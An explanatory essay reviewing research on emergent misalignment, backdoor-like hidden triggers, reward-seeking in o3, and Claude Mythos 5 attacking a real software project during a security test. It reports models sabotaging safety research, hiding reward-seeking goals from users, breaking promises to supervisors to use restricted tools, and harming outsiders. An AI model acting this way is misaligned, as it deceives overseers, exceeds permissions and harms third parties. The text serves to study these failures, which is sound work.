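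Ability is harder to measure after such training than it appears from the table. A model trained to give bad medical advice will score lower on a medical test even if it still knows as much medicine as before.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned several well-behaved chat models, giving them a short extra round of training on programming tasks answered with code that contained security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code but also gave toxic answers to general questions, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). This effect, which became known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026.

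Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so extra programming practice was not the cause. Insecure code did not have it either when the examples presented the code as educational. The models seem to have learned more from what the flaws implied about whoever wrote the code than from the flaws themselves.

Evans explained this to Qureshi (2026) in an interview for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. A chatbot plays a character, the helpful assistant, and fine-tuning can change which character it plays. Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to an assistant that is malicious in general, and 1 in 100,000 to one that is malicious about code but kind about everything else. Both characters would write the insecure code, so the examples favour them equally and the generally malicious one stays 100 times as likely. If the code is for a lesson, a kind tutor would write it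 too, so the examples barely favour a malicious character. Evans added that this explanation is incomplete, because neural networks can also learn very narrow habits.

His team also produced a misaligned model without using any bad examples. They trained it on 90 personal facts, such as a favourite soup and a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler but would have seemed harmless to someone checking them one at a time. The model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the training data.

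### How far the harm goes, and how far it can be undone

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 6,000 insecure answers to coding tasks or 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. They then tried to realign the models by training them again on secure code or on the right answers to the same trivia questions. At each stage, the models responded to 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice, and GPT-4.1 graded the responses. The table gives average harm on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (overtly harmful).

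| Training material | Original models | After bad examples | After realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Code | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

The researchers generated ten responses to each prompt and counted only the worst, so these scores are not the share of responses that were harmful. A model that gives harmful responses 10% of the time has a 65% chance of giving at least one in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The researchers tested the original models the same way, so the increase is real, but users would get harmful answers less often than a score of 0.71 might suggest.

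Realignment worked best on the largest model. Training on wrong trivia answers raised its harm score to 0.80, and training on right ones then lowered it to 0.18. The smaller models recovered less, and the smallest one trained on code did not improve (0.21 before realignment and 0.23 after).

It is less clear whether stronger models are more easily misaligned. Among the models trained on trivia, the largest was the most harmful, but the middle one was the least harmful, at 0.60. Among those trained on code, the middle one was the most harmful, at 0.56. Vaugrante and colleagues used a much lower learning rate for the smallest model, so each example changed it less, which makes it hard to compare with the others. A summary published with Evans's interview describes stronger models as more vulnerable, but Evans himself said that the effect of strength is not well understood, though bigger models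 are clearly not immune.

Evans also described an experiment at Anthropic that suggests a model keeps much of its ability when its goals change. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. When researchers used it as a programming assistant on real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work, and he thought it made a reasonable attempt. It could hardly have done that if it had lost most of its programming skill. The experiment doesn't rule out a smaller loss, and detecting one would require testing the model's abilities before and after the training.

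Realigned models can also keep some bad behavior that ordinary tests don't detect. Evans's team trained a model on recipes that included something poisonous only if they contained fish or seafood. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question was about the maritime industry. The team found similar hidden triggers after corrective training, with misalignment often returning when a prompt resembled the original bad examples.

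A developer can greatly change a model's conduct without destroying its abilities, but will find it hard to change one value alone. For example, training on bad recipes led to advice about theft, and training on wrong trivia answers led to insults.

### Training for good conduct

Good conduct can spread in the same way. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI came close to the ideal experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They trained two copies of a model with the same amount of computing power. One copy received only ordinary reinforcement learning. For the other, they replaced 5% of the training material with realistic conversations in which they rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction.

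The copy with the special conversations did better on 44 of 53 other tests of conduct and benefit to users, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 tests and declined by one on three. In another version, all the special conversations were about health, yet the model's score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

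To test whether the conversations or the rewards caused the improvement, the researchers trained another copy on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This copy did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the copy rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven. The rewards therefore mattered more than the content of the conversations.

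The evidence that ability stayed the same is weaker. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that the training did not impair instruction following. A prompt asking for careful medical help also raised the average scores of both the trained copy and the ordinary one by about 0.09. But a model that follows instructions as well as before could still have become worse at mathematics.

The study also shows how an experiment can reveal a connection that comparing models misses. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different conduct tests had an average rank correlation of only 0.11, so knowing that one of these models was honest would help little in predicting its other scores. Yet training one model on a few good traits improved most of its scores together. Petrova and Burden found a much higher average correlation of 0.54, which was the basis for their general alignment factor. Their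 models came from nine companies, and differences between companies may explain much of the gap.

Beneficial training may also keep the effects of later bad training from spreading. The researchers took one model that had received the beneficial training and another that had not yet had any reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned both to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

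| Tests | No reinforcement learning | Beneficial training |
|---|---|---|
| Health (average of two) | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| General conduct (average of three) | 0.36 | 0.10 |

Both models became much worse at giving medical advice, but the one with the beneficial training kept most of its good conduct elsewhere. The comparison can't show whether the good traits protected it, because ordinary reinforcement learning might have done the same. But how far bad conduct spreads does depend on a model's earlier training, so a developer might be able to make one value easier to change without affecting the rest.

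### Training for ability can change what a model pursues

When developers use reinforcement learning to improve skills such as programming, a grader, usually an automated program, scores each of the model's attempts. The model might learn to do the task well, or it might learn to work out what the grader will score highly. As long as the grader rewards good work, both kinds of model behave alike.

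*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to test whether a model is trying to please its grader. The researchers used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at improving capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned each copy on invented articles and textbooks describing what its grader rewarded and what someone else, such as its users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred, and they fine-tuned a matching copy on the reverse information. If a model is trying to please the grader, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change.

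In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
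|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so the increase from 16 to 78 points is far too large to be chance variation between attempts. Without invented documents, the late model broke its promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. Believing the grader valued honesty was enough to make it keep its promise most of the time, even though the same documents described leadership as wanting the task finished at all costs.

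To check whether the late model was simply better at learning from documents, Højmark and colleagues also set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, in tests of programming style. The model's preference between these authorities changed comparatively little during training, while its tendency to side with the grader grew. They also tried the method on models whose loyalties they knew. In a shorter account, they describe training copies of an open OpenAI model to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please.

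This is good evidence that training for ability changed what o3 pursued, and so that its goals and abilities were not fully independent in construction in that run. The evidence doesn't apply directly to the o3 that OpenAI released, which had further training. It also doesn't show whether pleasing the grader was a terminal or an instrumental goal, because Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both.

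The effect may not appear in every model. In December 2026, the blogger vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). One negative result on a different model doesn't refute the finding for o3, but it is a reason not to assume that this kind of training always produces reward-seeking.

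### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, developed a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same computing power, training on more varied tasks favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post based on a simplified mathematical model, proposed a similar hypothesis.

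A toy calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts during training, and each success makes the strategy behind it 1% stronger. A habit that works on only one task, such as always running a particular check on a program, starts out 1,000 times as strong as working out what the grader wants. If all the attempts are at that one task, each strengthens both equally and the habit keeps its lead. If they are split evenly among ten tasks, the habit can succeed in only 100 attempts and grows 2.7-fold (1.01¹⁰⁰). Working out what the grader wants can succeed in all 1,000, so it grows about 21,000-fold (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰) and ends up nearly eight times as strong as the habit.

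Real training is more complicated because strategies compete and a model can't learn from a strategy it never tries. Sincerely trying to do what the user wants would also work across many tasks, so training on varied tasks doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over good intentions. Which one training favours depends on how the grader scores cases where pleasing it and doing the task properly require different actions.

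Developers vary the tasks partly to make models more generally capable. If the prediction is right, this creates a problem for them because the variety could also change what the models pursue. They could still build a broadly capable model that doesn't seek reward, but it might take extra work, such as the special conversations that Jagadeesh and colleagues used.

### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

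A model's judgement of an action can also differ from what it does. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on a real software project whose maintainers were not involved in the test. The attempt caused no harm. The institute then replayed the situation in a simulation to find out why the model attempted the attack.

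*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. According to AISI (2026), telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

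This looks like the difference between understanding that something is wrong and caring about it. Another possible explanation is that the model held different beliefs while working than when answering a question, as someone absorbed in a job can overlook a danger they would recognise if asked. During the task, it often reasoned that the people were part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues judged its reasons for thinking so to be invalid. The attack rate did not change when they told the model otherwise, which suggests that correcting the belief was not enough, though the model may not have believed them.

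Whichever explanation is right, the model's ability to recognise harm did not reliably prevent it from causing harm. Only asking models whether an action is wrong would not have revealed the problem.

### Personas and terminal goals

A critic could object that none of these experiments changed a terminal goal. Fine-tuning may only change the character a model plays, as an actor can play a murderer without becoming one. The ease of the changes gives the objection some support. If training on 800 trivia answers can make a model much more harmful and training on another 800 can undo a good part of that, the training may be selecting among characters the model could already play. When OpenAI repeated the insecure-code experiment, a model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

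The comparison with an actor assumes that someone with their own goals is behind the role. Evans currently guesses that most of a model's sophisticated planning takes place through its personas, not through a hidden agent underneath. If so, the persona's goals may be the only ones the model has. Some of them could be terminal goals even if they are easy to replace, because Bostrom's definition doesn't require a terminal goal to be permanent.

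Evans allows that reward-seeking may be an exception, a motive not fully integrated into the assistant persona. In Anthropic's experiment, the model that had learned to cheat sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful and harmless. Reward-seeking could be a goal behind the persona, or it could be part of another persona, since machines that hide their true aims are common characters in science fiction.

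Describing models in terms of goals may be part of the difficulty. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing them by the computations that influence their actions, each of which may become active only in certain contexts. On this view, the model trained on poisoned seafood recipes doesn't need one goal that explains both its advice to try freelancing and its advice to steal cargo. Different computations could produce the two answers, and the question of which answer reveals the model's terminal goal might have no answer.

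To tell whether a model has a goal or is playing a role, researchers would need to know what is happening inside it as well as how it behaves. Evans's team is working on activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary words. These oracles have recovered information that models were hiding, but they also make up explanations, so researchers can't yet rely on them to make this distinction.
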